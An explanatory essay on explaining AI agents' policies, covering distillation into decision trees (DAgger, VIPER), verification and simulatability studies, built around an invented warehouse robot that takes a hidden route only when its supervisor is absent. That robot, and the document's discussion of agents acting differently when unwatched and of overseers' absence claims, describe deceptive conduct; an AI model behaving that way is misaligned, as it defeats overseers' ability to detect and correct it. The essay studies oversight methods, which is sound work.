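# What would count as a complete explanation of an agent's policy

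## What a policy is and what explaining it could mean

A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into what it does. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial, error and reward, and researchers now use it for most kinds of AI agents, including those that run on large language models. Modern agents learn their policies in training instead of having engineers write them. The learned policy consists of millions or billions of numerical weights in a neural network, and nobody can simply read the rule off those numbers. Explaining a policy means giving people an account of the rule that they can use. Researchers disagree about how much that account must contain to count as complete. The disagreement matters most to people who oversee an agent that may act differently when nobody is watching.

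### States, actions and histories

A policy is usually written as π(a|s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. It can be deterministic, with one action for each state, or stochastic, with probabilities spread over several actions (Saulières, 2025, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). For a network that plays chess, the state is the position on the board plus a few facts the board does not show, such as whose turn it is, and the actions are the legal moves. A trajectory is the ordered record of states, actions and rewards in one run, which in chess is one game.

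Many agents never see the full state. A robot sees only what its camera picks up, and a poker program can't see its opponents' cards. Such an agent has to act on its history, meaning the observations, actions and rewards so far. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of environments for training and testing language-model agents, defines a policy as a map from histories to probability distributions over actions. If s includes the history, the same notation also covers agents with memory.

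For a language-model agent, then, the state is everything in its context, the text the model receives before it produces its next output, so changing one word anywhere in the context gives a different state. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the technical report on a family of language models, lists the contents of the context as the task instruction, the conversation so far, the outputs of tools, and any files or other products of the agent's own work. An action is one completion, which may contain reasoning, a request to run a tool, a message to a sub-agent, or a mixture of these. *Represented but Not Used* (2026), a study of how such agents choose their actions, uses nearly the same definition and calls the current observation together with the history a "decision state".

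There is less agreement about which parts of the system belong to the agent. Ordinary software around the model manages its memory, routes its tool calls and decides when to call it again. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* counts that software as part of the environment. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) counts it as part of the agent, and divides the policy between the base model and the surrounding "scaffold". An explanation of an agent has to state which definition it uses, because a flawless account of the model's weights would explain the whole policy under the first and only part of it under the second.

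The state space is the set of all states the agent could face, including those that never came up in training or testing. The state distribution is how often each state occurs under given conditions, and it depends partly on the agent's own actions. For example, a chess program that never opens with its king's pawn will never face the replies to that move.

### An invented warehouse agent

The following example is an invention, small enough to check by hand.

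A robot moves on a grid of 10 by 10 cells in a warehouse where a supervisor is either present or absent, so there are 100 × 2 = 200 states. The robot's four actions are steps north, south, east and west. The depot opens off the north wall at the tenth column from the west, and a side door opens off the south wall at the sixth. The robot heads for the depot when the supervisor is present and for the side door when the supervisor is absent. On either route, it moves along its row until it reaches its destination's column, then turns towards the wall.

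In the five western columns, both routes begin with a step east, so the robot does what an honest robot would do in 50 of the 100 unwatched states and something different in the other 50. Suppose also that the supervisor is present for 99% of the steps in the robot's log, and that the unwatched steps are spread evenly across the grid.

Someone reads the log and offers an explanation: it heads for the depot. On the logged steps, this matches the robot's actions in

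0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995, or 99.5% of cases.

On the state space, with every state counted once, it matches in

(100 + 50) / 200 = 0.75, or 75% of cases.

Both figures are correct. They differ because unwatched states have a weight of 1% in the log and 50% in the plain count. When the explanation is a copy that can act on its own, engineers call this share of matching actions its fidelity. A fidelity score means little unless we know the distribution of states used to compute it. The 0.5% of logged actions that the explanation gets wrong is also the only part of the robot's behavior that the supervisor would urgently want to know about.

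### One action, one behaviour, the whole policy

People ask for explanations of different things. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, pooled three surveys of explainable reinforcement learning and sorted the papers by what each method is meant to explain. They counted 192 papers on whole policies, 105 on single actions, 11 on single trajectories, and a few more on the agent's objective or how it learned.

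Explaining an action means answering a question such as why the robot stepped south at step 82. The answer might be that the side door was to the south and the supervisor had left. That answer is true of one moment, but it leaves open whether the robot does this often.

A behaviour is a pattern that recurs across many runs, and Rachum and colleagues argue that the field had no formal definition of one. They define a behaviour measure as any function m that takes a policy and returns a number, which is higher when the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For the warehouse robot, m could be the average probability of a step towards the side door across the 50 unwatched states where the routes split. The robot scores 1 and an honest robot scores 0. We can compute m without waiting for the supervisor to leave, because it depends only on what the policy would do in a fixed list of states.

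Some faults exist only at this level. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender with millions of songs that plays *The Final Countdown* for 10% of queries. Each play is a reasonable choice, so there is nothing to explain about any one action, but playing the song that often is a bug.

They also hold that the whole policy is too broad a target for someone investigating a known fault. If a warehouse robot speeds towards people, an account of how well it stacks boxes is irrelevant. That seems right for known faults, but the case for explaining whole policies rests largely on faults that nobody has thought to ask about. To write down m, one must already suspect the behaviour, and a supervisor who has only ever seen the robot go to the depot has no reason to write a measure about the side door.

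### Complete by what standard

Two accounts of the warehouse robot omit nothing: the full list of its network's weights, and a table of the action for each of its 200 states. A patient reader might spot the pattern in the table, but only because the warehouse is tiny. Nobody will ever print such a table for a language-model agent, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) allows about 10^47 different texts just ten tokens long. Someone could print the agent's weights, but the list would be of little use. Even ResNet, an image classifier that was already old by 2026, has some fifty million weights and performs about ten billion operations to classify one picture.

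Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), the source of those ResNet figures, proposed in *Explaining Explanations* that researchers judge explanations on two separate scales. Interpretability is whether a description is simple enough for a person to follow and uses words that mean something to that person. Completeness is whether the description is accurate, and in how many situations it lets people anticipate what the system will do. They say that revealing every operation and parameter gives a "perfectly complete" explanation, which is usually not interpretable, while the descriptions people find easiest often predict poorly. They therefore want researchers to judge a method along the whole curve between these extremes, and they call it unethical to win users' trust with a simplification whose limits the users cannot see. "It heads for the depot" would be an example of such a simplification.

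Whether the list of weights is complete, in the sense of letting people anticipate behaviour, depends on who or what is using it. A computer loaded with the weights can anticipate every action by running the agent, but a person with a printout of them can anticipate almost none.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the same puzzle: researchers do not understand a network even though they know its weights exactly, can compute its output for any input and can intervene at any point inside it. Physicists have never had such access to anything. They argue that researchers lack a useful kind of compression. An explanation uses regularities to let a person reproduce or predict many observations from something much shorter. Being shorter is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to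 understand. They add that an explanation can match a network's outputs while getting its workings wrong. One explanation of the warehouse robot might be that it looks up each cell in a memorised list, and another that it works out the direction of a target. Both could match all 200 actions, but at most one describes the steps the network takes.

Zerilli argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that people often don't need a complete explanation to judge whether an automated decision is justified. They often need only what they would accept from a human official, which is reasons in terms of beliefs and goals that predict the official's conduct reasonably well. For example, people can learn why a town council limited the height of buildings without scanning its members' brains. A compact account can also predict surprisingly well. Zerilli cites a risk-assessment tool used by several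 US law enforcement agencies that drew on 137 variables, but whose output outsiders could predict from a person's age and number of previous convictions.

This is a good argument for parole scores and loan decisions, the kind of case Zerilli has in mind. But it assumes, as Zerilli states openly, that such systems are not sophisticated enough to have deceptive motives, and it is much weaker without that assumption. If the warehouse robot had a hidden errand, a tidy story about its beliefs and goals would still fit the log.

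Daniel Filan, an AI alignment researcher, set a far more demanding standard, which he called mechanistic transparency. The aim is a tool that takes a trained network and returns something like pseudocode, a plain outline of the network's algorithm that its developers can understand without running the system. The outline may use large building blocks such as "sort" or "detect cats", provided each block breaks down into smaller ones until the pieces are small enough to work through with pen and paper within an hour. The pieces must fit back together into the original network, or one so close that the differences do not matter. A small decision tree (a short chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action) would pass, but a vast one might not, even though a person can follow any single path through it.

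In *An analytic perspective on AI alignment* (2020), Filan explains why he asks for so much. Developers cannot simulate every situation a system will meet after release, partly because the system's own actions change what it meets. His example is RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored at the time. No training run could contain its factors, and a system might behave differently if it saw them. Developers who could read the system's algorithm might find that condition beforehand.

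One reply to the post objected that even trained computer scientists do not understand a laptop in this sense, although people designed laptops to be understood and wrote textbooks about them. The critic also expected the effort required to grow faster than the size of the network, and noted that researchers had already spent years on a single image classifier. Filan answered that only a system's developers need to understand it, that planning may well involve more clearly defined algorithms than image recognition does, and that hardly anyone had tried, but he granted that the question was open.

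These positions rest on four tests that an explanation might have to pass. The prediction test is whether a person or another model can use the explanation to predict what the agent will do. The causal sufficiency test is whether the mechanism named in the explanation still produces the behaviour when researchers neutralise the rest of the network. The compression test measures how few bits it takes to state the explanation together with whatever it fails to explain. The coverage test measures how much of the state space the explanation has been shown to hold for.

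An explanation can do well on one test and badly on another. The list of weights covers every state and predicts every action for anyone with a computer, but it compresses nothing. The 200-row table also covers every state but contains no mechanism. "It heads for the depot" is short and predicts 99.5% of the log, but it is wrong in a quarter of the state space.

### Existence claims and absence claims

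How much of this an overseer needs depends on the claim they want to make. They might make an existence claim, such as that the robot has a mechanism that sends it to the side door when it is alone, or an absence claim, such as that it has no such mechanism anywhere.

An existence claim can rest on a small part of the policy. One step south in the right unwatched cell proves that the robot doesn't always go to the depot. Showing whether the step was deceptive takes more evidence, since a faulty sensor could also send the robot the wrong way, which would be an error. Behaviour is deceptive when it works by giving overseers a false belief, such as the belief that the robot always goes to the depot. Even so, researchers who find the responsible part of the network and show that it causes the behaviour have made their case without explaining how the robot does anything else.

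A claim that a behavior is absent has no such shortcut. Someone who draws 100 steps at random from the log has a 61% chance (0.995 multiplied by itself 100 times) of seeing no departure from the depot route, and may report a clean record in good faith. In the warehouse, it is easy to avoid this error by testing all 200 states, but the result holds only if those states include everything the robot responds to. If the robot also responds to the time of day, which the grid leaves out, there are more than 200 states to test. Nobody can test every state of a language-model agent, so the overseer has to support the claim in some other way.

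Developers make absence claims about real systems. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a since-superseded model from early 2026, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals" that would raise the risk of sabotage, and it rated the overall risk as very low but not negligible. It also wrote that it did not believe the model's capacity for deception was great enough to invalidate the company's evidence. The claim about goals depends on this second absence claim, because a model able to deceive its examiners that well could have produced the same evidence with or without the goals.

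## Copying a policy into a smaller network or a decision tree

An overseer who can't test an agent in every state can try to copy its policy into a model small enough for a person to read or a computer to check in full, and then look for the unwanted behaviour in the copy. For the warehouse robot, a decision tree with nine nodes is enough: four tests and five actions. The top node tests whether the supervisor is present. If so, the next node tests whether the robot is west of the tenth column, and the robot steps east if it is and north if it isn't. If the supervisor is absent, two other nodes compare the robot's column with the sixth, and the robot steps east, west or south. The tree matches the robot in all 200 states, and anyone who reads it will see that the robot heads for the side door when the supervisor is absent.

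That tree was easy to write because we already knew the rule. With a real network, engineers have to train the copy on examples of what the network does, so the result depends heavily on which examples they collect.

### Training a student on a teacher's actions

Policy distillation means training a second model, the student, to imitate the actions of a first, the teacher. Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues tested this on ten Atari games in *Policy Distillation* (2015), using deep Q-networks as teachers. For each possible action, the network outputs a Q-value, Q(s,a), which estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and plays as well as it can afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

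The trained teacher plays the game while engineers store each state with the teacher's Q-values for it. They then train the student on these pairs by supervised learning, which doesn't require the game's score.

The choice of loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, turned out to matter a great deal. When Rusu and colleagues trained students to reproduce the Q-values themselves, the student for the game Breakout reached only 34% of its teacher's score. The best action often wins by a tiny margin, so a student can get every Q-value nearly right and still rank the actions wrongly. Training on the teacher's top action alone brought the figure to 78%. The best loss, at 95%, first turns the Q-values into probabilities:

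p(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/τ)

It then measures how far the student's own probabilities q(a|s) are from these, summed over the stored states and the actions:

L = Σ_s Σ_a p(a|s) × ln[ p(a|s) / q(a|s) ]

L is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's in every stored state. The temperature τ sets how strongly small differences in Q-value affect the probabilities. If two actions have Q-values of 5.00 and 5.02, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 49.5% and 50.5%. A temperature of 0.01, the setting that worked best, gives 12% and 88%.

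Students with a fifteenth of their teachers' parameters scored about as well as the teachers on average, and the smallest, with 62,000 parameters, kept 84% of the teachers' score. Rusu and colleagues started the test games from positions that human experts had reached, so the students could not succeed by replaying memorised sequences.

This is impressive compression, but nobody can read a rule off 62,000 weights any more than off a million. The copy can serve as an explanation only if the student is a kind of model that people can read or software can analyse, and small models of that kind often imitate the policy less well.

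### Why the student has to supply the states

Rusu and colleagues took all their training states from the teacher's own play. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains what can go wrong with that. Suppose the student picks a different action from the teacher in a fraction ε of the states the teacher visits, and an episode lasts T steps. After a mistake, the student may be in a state the teacher never visited, where it has had no training, and it may go on making mistakes until the episode ends. The student has a chance of about ε of making a first mistake at each step, and up to T more can follow, so the expected number of mistakes can be as high as T²ε. A student that errs in one state in a thousand could average up to 10 mistakes in an episode of 100 steps, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't compound.

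Ross and colleagues saw this in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game on a track that floats in space, they trained a simple steering controller on a human driver's laps. Adding more laps did not reduce its falls, because most of the laps were alike and didn't show the controller how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher always jumped well before an obstacle, so the training data had no examples of being pressed against one. The student often ended up in that position and stayed there.

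Their remedy is a procedure called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Run the teacher, record each state with the teacher's action, and train a first student on these pairs.
2. Run the student and record the states it reaches.
3. Record what the teacher would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs to the old ones, train a new student on the whole pool, and go back to step 2.

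After a set number of rounds, the engineers keep the student that does best in validation. After 15 rounds, the student in the racing game no longer fell off the track. In theory, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to T instead of T².

Later work has narrowed the case for DAgger, but the worry about errors growing over an episode still holds for students simple enough to read. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that a student trained only on a deterministic teacher's runs can also avoid the quadratic growth if training maximises the log-probability of the teacher's actions. But their main results assume that some setting of the student reproduces the teacher exactly, and a tree small enough to read is unlikely to do that for a large network. Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction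 Barrier*, studied students that cannot match their teacher. They found that the student's error, relative to the best its type of model could achieve, grows with the length of the episode, and that no loss based on predicting one step at a time avoids this.

DAgger does not help, however, with states that are rare because they seldom occur in the environment. Suppose an engineer distils the warehouse robot's policy into a tree of at most three nodes. The best such tree for the log is the depot rule, "east until the tenth column, then north", which matches 99.5% of logged steps. When this tree controls the robot, the supervisor is still there 99% of the time, because the supervisor's presence doesn't depend on what the robot does. Each round of DAgger therefore adds data in which only about 1% of steps are unwatched, and the depot rule remains the best tree of that size.

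### VIPER

The best-known method for distilling a policy into a decision tree is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They wanted policies whose properties a computer could prove, and trees suit that purpose because each path from the top to an action is a list of inequalities.

VIPER starts from a trained network, the oracle, and collects data as DAgger does: the current tree plays, the oracle supplies the right action for each state, and the pool grows. The new part is a weight for each state:

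w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s,a)

Here V(s) is the oracle's expected reward from state s onwards, and the second term is its expected reward after the worst possible action. In Pong, w(s) is small while the ball is far away, since the paddle has time to correct any move, and large when the ball is about to pass. VIPER samples a new training set from the pool in proportion to these weights and passes it to CART, a standard tree-building algorithm from 1984. CART repeatedly picks the input and threshold that best separate the actions. At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best in validation. The theory behind the weighting guarantees good performance only for losses with a certain mathematical form, which trees don't have, so for trees the method is a heuristic.

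Copying a policy works well on small tasks. To play perfect Pong, DAgger without the weights needed a tree of 7,967 nodes, and VIPER needed 769. The table gives the sizes and scores of VIPER's trees.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balance a pole on a moving cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong (one paddle against a wall) | 31 | 250 | 250 |
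| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The weighting could also give rare states a larger share of the training data. If a wrong step lost the warehouse robot 20 times as much reward when unwatched, according to the network's Q-values, unwatched states would rise from 1% of the training data to about 17%. But many networks don't produce Q-values. For those, Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the network's action probabilities. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), which extracts policies as rules in the programming language Prolog, uses the gap between the network's two highest action scores in its version of VIPER. Both substitutes measure how strongly the network prefers one action over others, and only indirectly how much reward a mistake would lose.

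### What the proofs covered

Bastani and colleagues wanted to show that the tree never loses at toy Pong. They set out to prove that whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, within a given range of speeds, it is back in the upper half within 40 steps. If this always holds, it holds again from the new position, so the ball keeps returning forever. Within each region of the state space, the tree's choice and the ball's motion both follow linear formulas, so the claim can be written as one long formula made of linear inequalities. A solver program can then search for a starting position that makes the formula false.

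The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The tree had played perfectly in ordinary testing. Bastani and colleagues found two fixes: a new node at the top of the tree that takes a safer action in that situation, and a slightly longer paddle. With either fix, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

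For cart-pole, the solver proved that the pole stays up for the first ten steps from any start close to upright, using a linear approximation of the physics. The team also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the cart and pole settle back to rest after a small push. Neither the tree nor the network it was copied from was stable. Both had perfect scores, but the score only required the pole not to fall. The team had to train another three-node tree from a different teacher, a classical control method with a stability guarantee. They proved that this tree was stable within a small region around the balance point, again using an approximation of the physics.

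*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* could not prove that its decision tree wins at Atari Pong, because it had no formula for the game's physics. Instead, it measured the tree's robustness by calculating how far the inputs could shift around each of five randomly chosen states before the tree changed its action. Each calculation took under three seconds. For a neural network, a specialised tool took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

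Later research has found limits to VIPER. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) applies the same idea to teams of agents, with 50 input numbers per agent. Its trees contain about 1,800 tests per agent in the shallower version and 4,200 in the deeper one, far more than a person can hold in mind. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) make the same complaint about extracted trees in general and study how to prune them. VIPER's trees also perform worse than the original networks on harder tasks. In a comparison in *DiPRL* (2026), the trees scored 0.55 against the networks' 0.97 on DoorKey, a puzzle about unlocking a door, and 164 against 283 on a simulated moon landing.

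### Equal reward with different actions

Most of these results are about reward. A student that earns as much reward as its teacher is a good replacement, but it may earn that reward in a different way, in which case it explains little about the teacher.

Bastani and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a corridor has a large prize near the left end and a slightly smaller one at the right end. To collect the large prize, the agent must walk left and turn down at one cell. A student that always walks left agrees with the oracle at every step except that turn but gets no reward, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere and gets nearly the full amount.

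Real tasks show the same split. One of the Atari students scored 155% of its teacher's result in the game Q*bert, which it could not have done by taking the same actions. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) measured fidelity directly. One of its tasks was mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The state is just two numbers, the car's position and its speed. The extracted tree chose the same action as the original controller in 81.3% of test states, compared with 78.6% for a tree built with CART alone. If the disagreements fell at random, a tree with 81.3% fidelity would match ten actions in a row only about 13% of the time.

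Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, distilled agents that command small squads in the war game StarCraft II. How often a copy agreed with its teacher was a poor guide to how often it won. In battles of eight marines a side, a VIPER tree agreed with its teacher on 76.5% of actions and won 0.7% of games, while a different kind of simple model, trained by the paper's own method, agreed on 76.9% and won 78.8%. In battles of three a side, VIPER's tree agreed on only 66.0% of actions but won 77.8% of games.

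Liu and colleagues blame VIPER's weighting, which is designed to increase reward and does not measure agreement with the teacher. They add a penalty for disagreement. Their trees reached 89.3% fidelity in the smaller battles, but beat VIPER's trees by less than three points in the larger ones.

The data that DAgger adds can also make a copy less like its original. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* that the tree is shaped partly by states the student visits but the teacher might never meet. They trained small trees to play Pong and compared the states each student visited with those its teacher visited, on a scale where zero means no difference. Their own method, trained only on the teacher's runs, scored 0.09 and VIPER scored 0.34, although the two earned similar rewards. VIPER trained without the student's runs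 stayed about as close to the teacher as Li and colleagues' trees did, but its game score fell from 21 to −7.6.

An engineer therefore has to decide what the tree is for. If it will run the system, it needs training on its own mistakes, whereas a tree meant to describe the network has to choose the same actions as the network in the states the network will face, including the rare ones.

### Forty thousand small programs

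Other kinds of student can be readable too, and people disagree about whether trees are the most readable. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared four types: linear formulas, ordinary decision trees with 4 to 128 nodes, trees whose tests can combine several inputs, and very small neural networks. They distilled publicly available expert networks for classic control problems, simulated robots and four Atari games into about 40,000 students.

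To compare such different students fairly, they rewrote each one as a plain Python program with every multiplication and comparison written out in order, which they call unfolding. They then used two measurements as proxies for how easily a person could work through the policy. The time the program takes to choose one action represents the effort of following a single decision, and its size in bytes represents the effort of reading the whole policy. Without unfolding, students of the same type got almost the same measurements even when they had very different numbers of parameters.

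The two measurements rank trees and networks differently. Trees are quicker to run, because a single decision uses only one path, but a small network can make a shorter program than a tree. No one type gave the best balance of simplicity and reward across tasks. A small network did best on the moon landing, and a tree did best on Pong. On the moon landing, students could be made simpler up to a point without losing reward. On Pong, only fairly simple students solved the game, perhaps because simplicity kept them from overfitting their training data.

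Students almost always matched the expert on the classic control problems, but on average they fell short on the robots and the Atari games, which have bigger inputs. No student of any type solved Seaquest, a submarine game whose state consists of 180 numbers.

This is good evidence that small programs can do some jobs as well as large networks. It is weaker evidence about explanation, because the study scores students by reward and measures the programs instead of testing human readers. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether they can predict an agent's behavior from a tree.

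### Running the tree instead of the network

A proof about a tree applies to the original network only in the states where the two choose the same action. In toy Pong, the tree missed the ball near the edge, but the network did not. Bastani and colleagues add that they had no way of knowing whether the network had faults of its own. Their proof that the repaired tree never loses does not show whether the network can lose.

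The reverse case, where the network has a fault that the tree lacks, is the dangerous one for oversight. A solver could instantly prove that the three-node tree that sends the warehouse robot to the depot never heads for the side door from any of the 200 states. The proof would be correct, but the robot would still leave by the side door whenever it was alone. High fidelity on the log doesn't help, because the 0.5% of steps where the tree and the robot choose differently are the ones that matter. To rule out such faults, the overseer would need to know where the two agree across the whole state space, which requires analysing the network itself. Some researchers try to prove properties of neural policies directly, as in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), but if that worked for this network, the overseer wouldn't need the tree.

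If the warehouse switches off the network and uses the tree to control the robot, the explanation is the policy. The tree no longer has to match the network to explain what the robot does, and the proof that the tree never sends the robot to the side door is now a proof about the robot. The tree can still have faults, including ones it copied from the network. A faithful nine-node copy would include the errand, but any reader or solver could find it there.

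Where a tree performs well enough, replacing the network with it is the better use of distillation. The proofs still depend on a model of the world, such as toy Pong's frictionless ball or the approximate physics of the cart, and the operator may have to accept worse performance, as on DoorKey. But the operator can measure a loss of performance before switching to the tree, which isn't possible with a hidden fault.

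### Images, language and programs written by language models

One objection is that trees can't do the jobs that people most want to oversee. Each test in an ordinary tree compares one input with a threshold. In an image the inputs are pixels, and the brightness of one pixel is almost useless in a game like Pong, where the ball could be anywhere on the screen. VIPER's Pong tree instead received the position and speed of the ball and similar facts about the paddle, which a separate step had extracted from the image. Kohler and colleagues likewise used versions of the Atari games that supply the objects as numbers. If someone deployed these trees, the extraction step would be part of the policy, and the proofs would not cover it. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that VIPER suits only tasks with few inputs. Language is harder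 still, because a tree would have to test for individual words, and the same request can be worded in many ways.

In a newer approach, a language model writes the policy as an ordinary program, which can contain loops, variables and calculations that would need thousands of nodes in a decision tree. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reviews this work, including Code as Policies, a 2023 system in which a language model writes Python that combines a robot's basic movements with conditional rules. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) adds an evolutionary search over such programs and reports performance competitive with standard reinforcement learning.

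The results have improved quickly. *Code to Control* (2026) compares its programs with networks trained by PPO, a standard method for training policy networks. The programs beat networks trained for 100,000 steps on all six Atari games tested, and beat networks trained for 20 million steps on three of them. In *Program Distillation* (2026), a language model writes a program for a control task and revises it over many rounds. The final programs averaged 0.728 on a normalised scale across 27 tasks, ahead of PPO, and they run on an ordinary processor without calling the language model again.

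These programs replace a network instead of describing one, so they have the same advantage as a deployed tree. They don't explain the language model that wrote them. A program that steers by the position of a ball still needs something to find the ball. A program with loops and memory can also be much harder to prove things about than a tree.

*Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (2025) addresses the last problem for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. A language model turns the instruction into a formal specification, then writes code to meet it. A solver checks the code against the specification, and if the check fails, the model revises the code using the errors. But the model also wrote the specification, so if it misinterpreted the instruction, the solver will approve code that does the wrong thing.

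In *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026), a project on a survival game, coding agents rewrote an existing program policy to make it faster and to move its rules into a separate table. The researchers had run the original on a fixed set of worlds and recorded its action at every decision, and each rewrite had to match that record. One rewrite ran 4.9 times faster. This fidelity test allows no disagreement, so it is much stricter than the 81% of the mountain-car tree, but it covers only the situations that came up in those worlds. A rewrite could act differently in other situations and still pass.

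## Predicting what the agent will do next

Even a nine-node tree may be hard to use, so a more direct test than counting nodes is to give people the explanation and ask them what the agent will do. The accuracy of their predictions is called simulatability. Another model can make the predictions instead.

An older and stricter meaning of the word concerns the model itself. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. That time limit could restrict either the size of the whole model or the computation needed for a single output, and these can differ greatly. The 769-node tree that plays Atari Pong is too big to hold in one's head, but if it is well balanced, one decision takes only about nine tests. Lipton concludes that no type of model is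 interpretable by nature, since a very deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

No large network can pass Lipton's test, because nobody can work through billions of multiplications. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, describe experiments that suit any model, because participants work from an explanation. In forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an input, and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output, and say what must change for the model to give a different one. In a variant, they say what the model would do if the input were changed.

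For the warehouse robot, a forward question might be which way it steps from the tenth column while the supervisor is present. It steps north. A counterfactual question is what it would do in the same cell if the supervisor left. It would step west, towards the side door. Someone who relies on "it heads for the depot" would get the first question right and the second wrong. Across all 100 cells, they would get the counterfactual question wrong 50 times.

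The usual measure of an explanation is the improvement it brings:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The subtraction matters because people can often guess what the agent will do without an explanation. Someone who assumes that warehouse robots go to the depot already predicts 99.5% of the log, so "it heads for the depot" has a gain of zero. Even a full and correct explanation can add only half a percentage point on the log. It adds 25 points on the state space, with every state counted once, and 50 points on the 100 questions about the supervisor leaving. How useful an explanation looks therefore depends heavily on which questions the experimenter picks.

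### A user study with a simulated rescue team

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind. The agents, a medic and an engineer, searched a grid of rooms for victims, some hidden under rubble that only the engineer could clear. Some agents followed a "rescue" strategy and dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them. Others followed a "search" strategy and explored every room first.

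To explain an action, the team first distilled the agent's policy into a decision tree with DAgger, using only recorded states and actions. They then took the path through the tree that led to the action, which is a short list of tests such as whether a certain room is still unexplored. They gave this list and a description of the task to a language model, which wrote an explanation in plain English.

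The 29 participants did not know which strategy the agent was following. They watched part of a run, predicted the next action, read an explanation, marked anything in it that seemed false or illogical, and predicted again. There were four kinds of explanation:

- the language model's account of the tree path
- a language model's account of a sample of the agent's states and actions, with no tree
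- the tree path itself, put into words by a fixed template
- an account by a human expert

The results are odds ratios, where the odds of a correct prediction are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. With the tree-based explanation, the odds were 4.01 times as high as with no explanation, 14.15 times as high as with the sample-based one, and 18.14 times as high as with the template. Multiplying the odds by four would raise a participant's accuracy from 50% to 80%, not quadruple it. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the tree-based explanations and the expert's, although a study of 29 people could easily miss a modest difference.

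The ratios also suggest that the weaker explanations made people's predictions worse. If the tree-based explanation beats no explanation by a factor of 4 and beats the sample-based explanation by a factor of 14, people probably predicted worse with the sample-based explanation than with none.

Participants didn't seem to notice this. When they compared pairs of explanations for helpfulness, they showed no significant preference between the tree-based and sample-based kinds. In interviews, some said they had seen that the sample-based explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but had still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of another agent. The errors participants marked were not significantly related to the actual errors. Participants also preferred the expert's explanations to the tree-based ones, although both led to similar accuracy.

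The sample-based explanations in the rescue study were plausible enough to please readers but made their predictions worse, which is a good reason to measure prediction instead of asking people what they like. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes plausibility (whether an explanation seems coherent to people) from utility (whether it helps them do something) and faithfulness (whether it matches how the model reached its output), and warns that an unfaithful explanation can give people unjustified confidence in a model.

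### A second model as the reader

Studies with people are slow and small, so researchers often have a language model make the predictions. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4, a model from 2023, write an explanation of each agent's behavior and then predict the agent's next action from it. An expert graded 20 answers for each type of situation. For agents that followed the search strategy, GPT-4 was right 80% to 95% of the time with tree-based explanations and 5% to 60% of the time with sample-based ones. Accuracy with tree-based explanations was only 40% in one situation, when a rescue agent was about to finish its current task. The tree path contains the tests that led to the present action and often nothing about what comes next.

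The most interesting states were those where both strategies call for the same action now but different actions next. GPT-4 tended to predict that the agent would rescue people as soon as it could. When the agent was exploring first instead, GPT-4 identified its strategy in 90% of these cases if given the tree path, and in none if given only samples or nothing. Newer models reason much better than GPT-4, but this mistake comes from wrong expectations as well as weak reasoning. A predictor that expects agents to do the obviously helpful thing may fail to recognize one that doesn't, even though it will score well on agents that do.

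A language model's success also doesn't show that a human supervisor could use the same tree, because the model can take in a tree with thousands of nodes. That is acceptable if a model will do the supervising, but if people will do it, researchers need to compare the model with people on at least a sample of cases.

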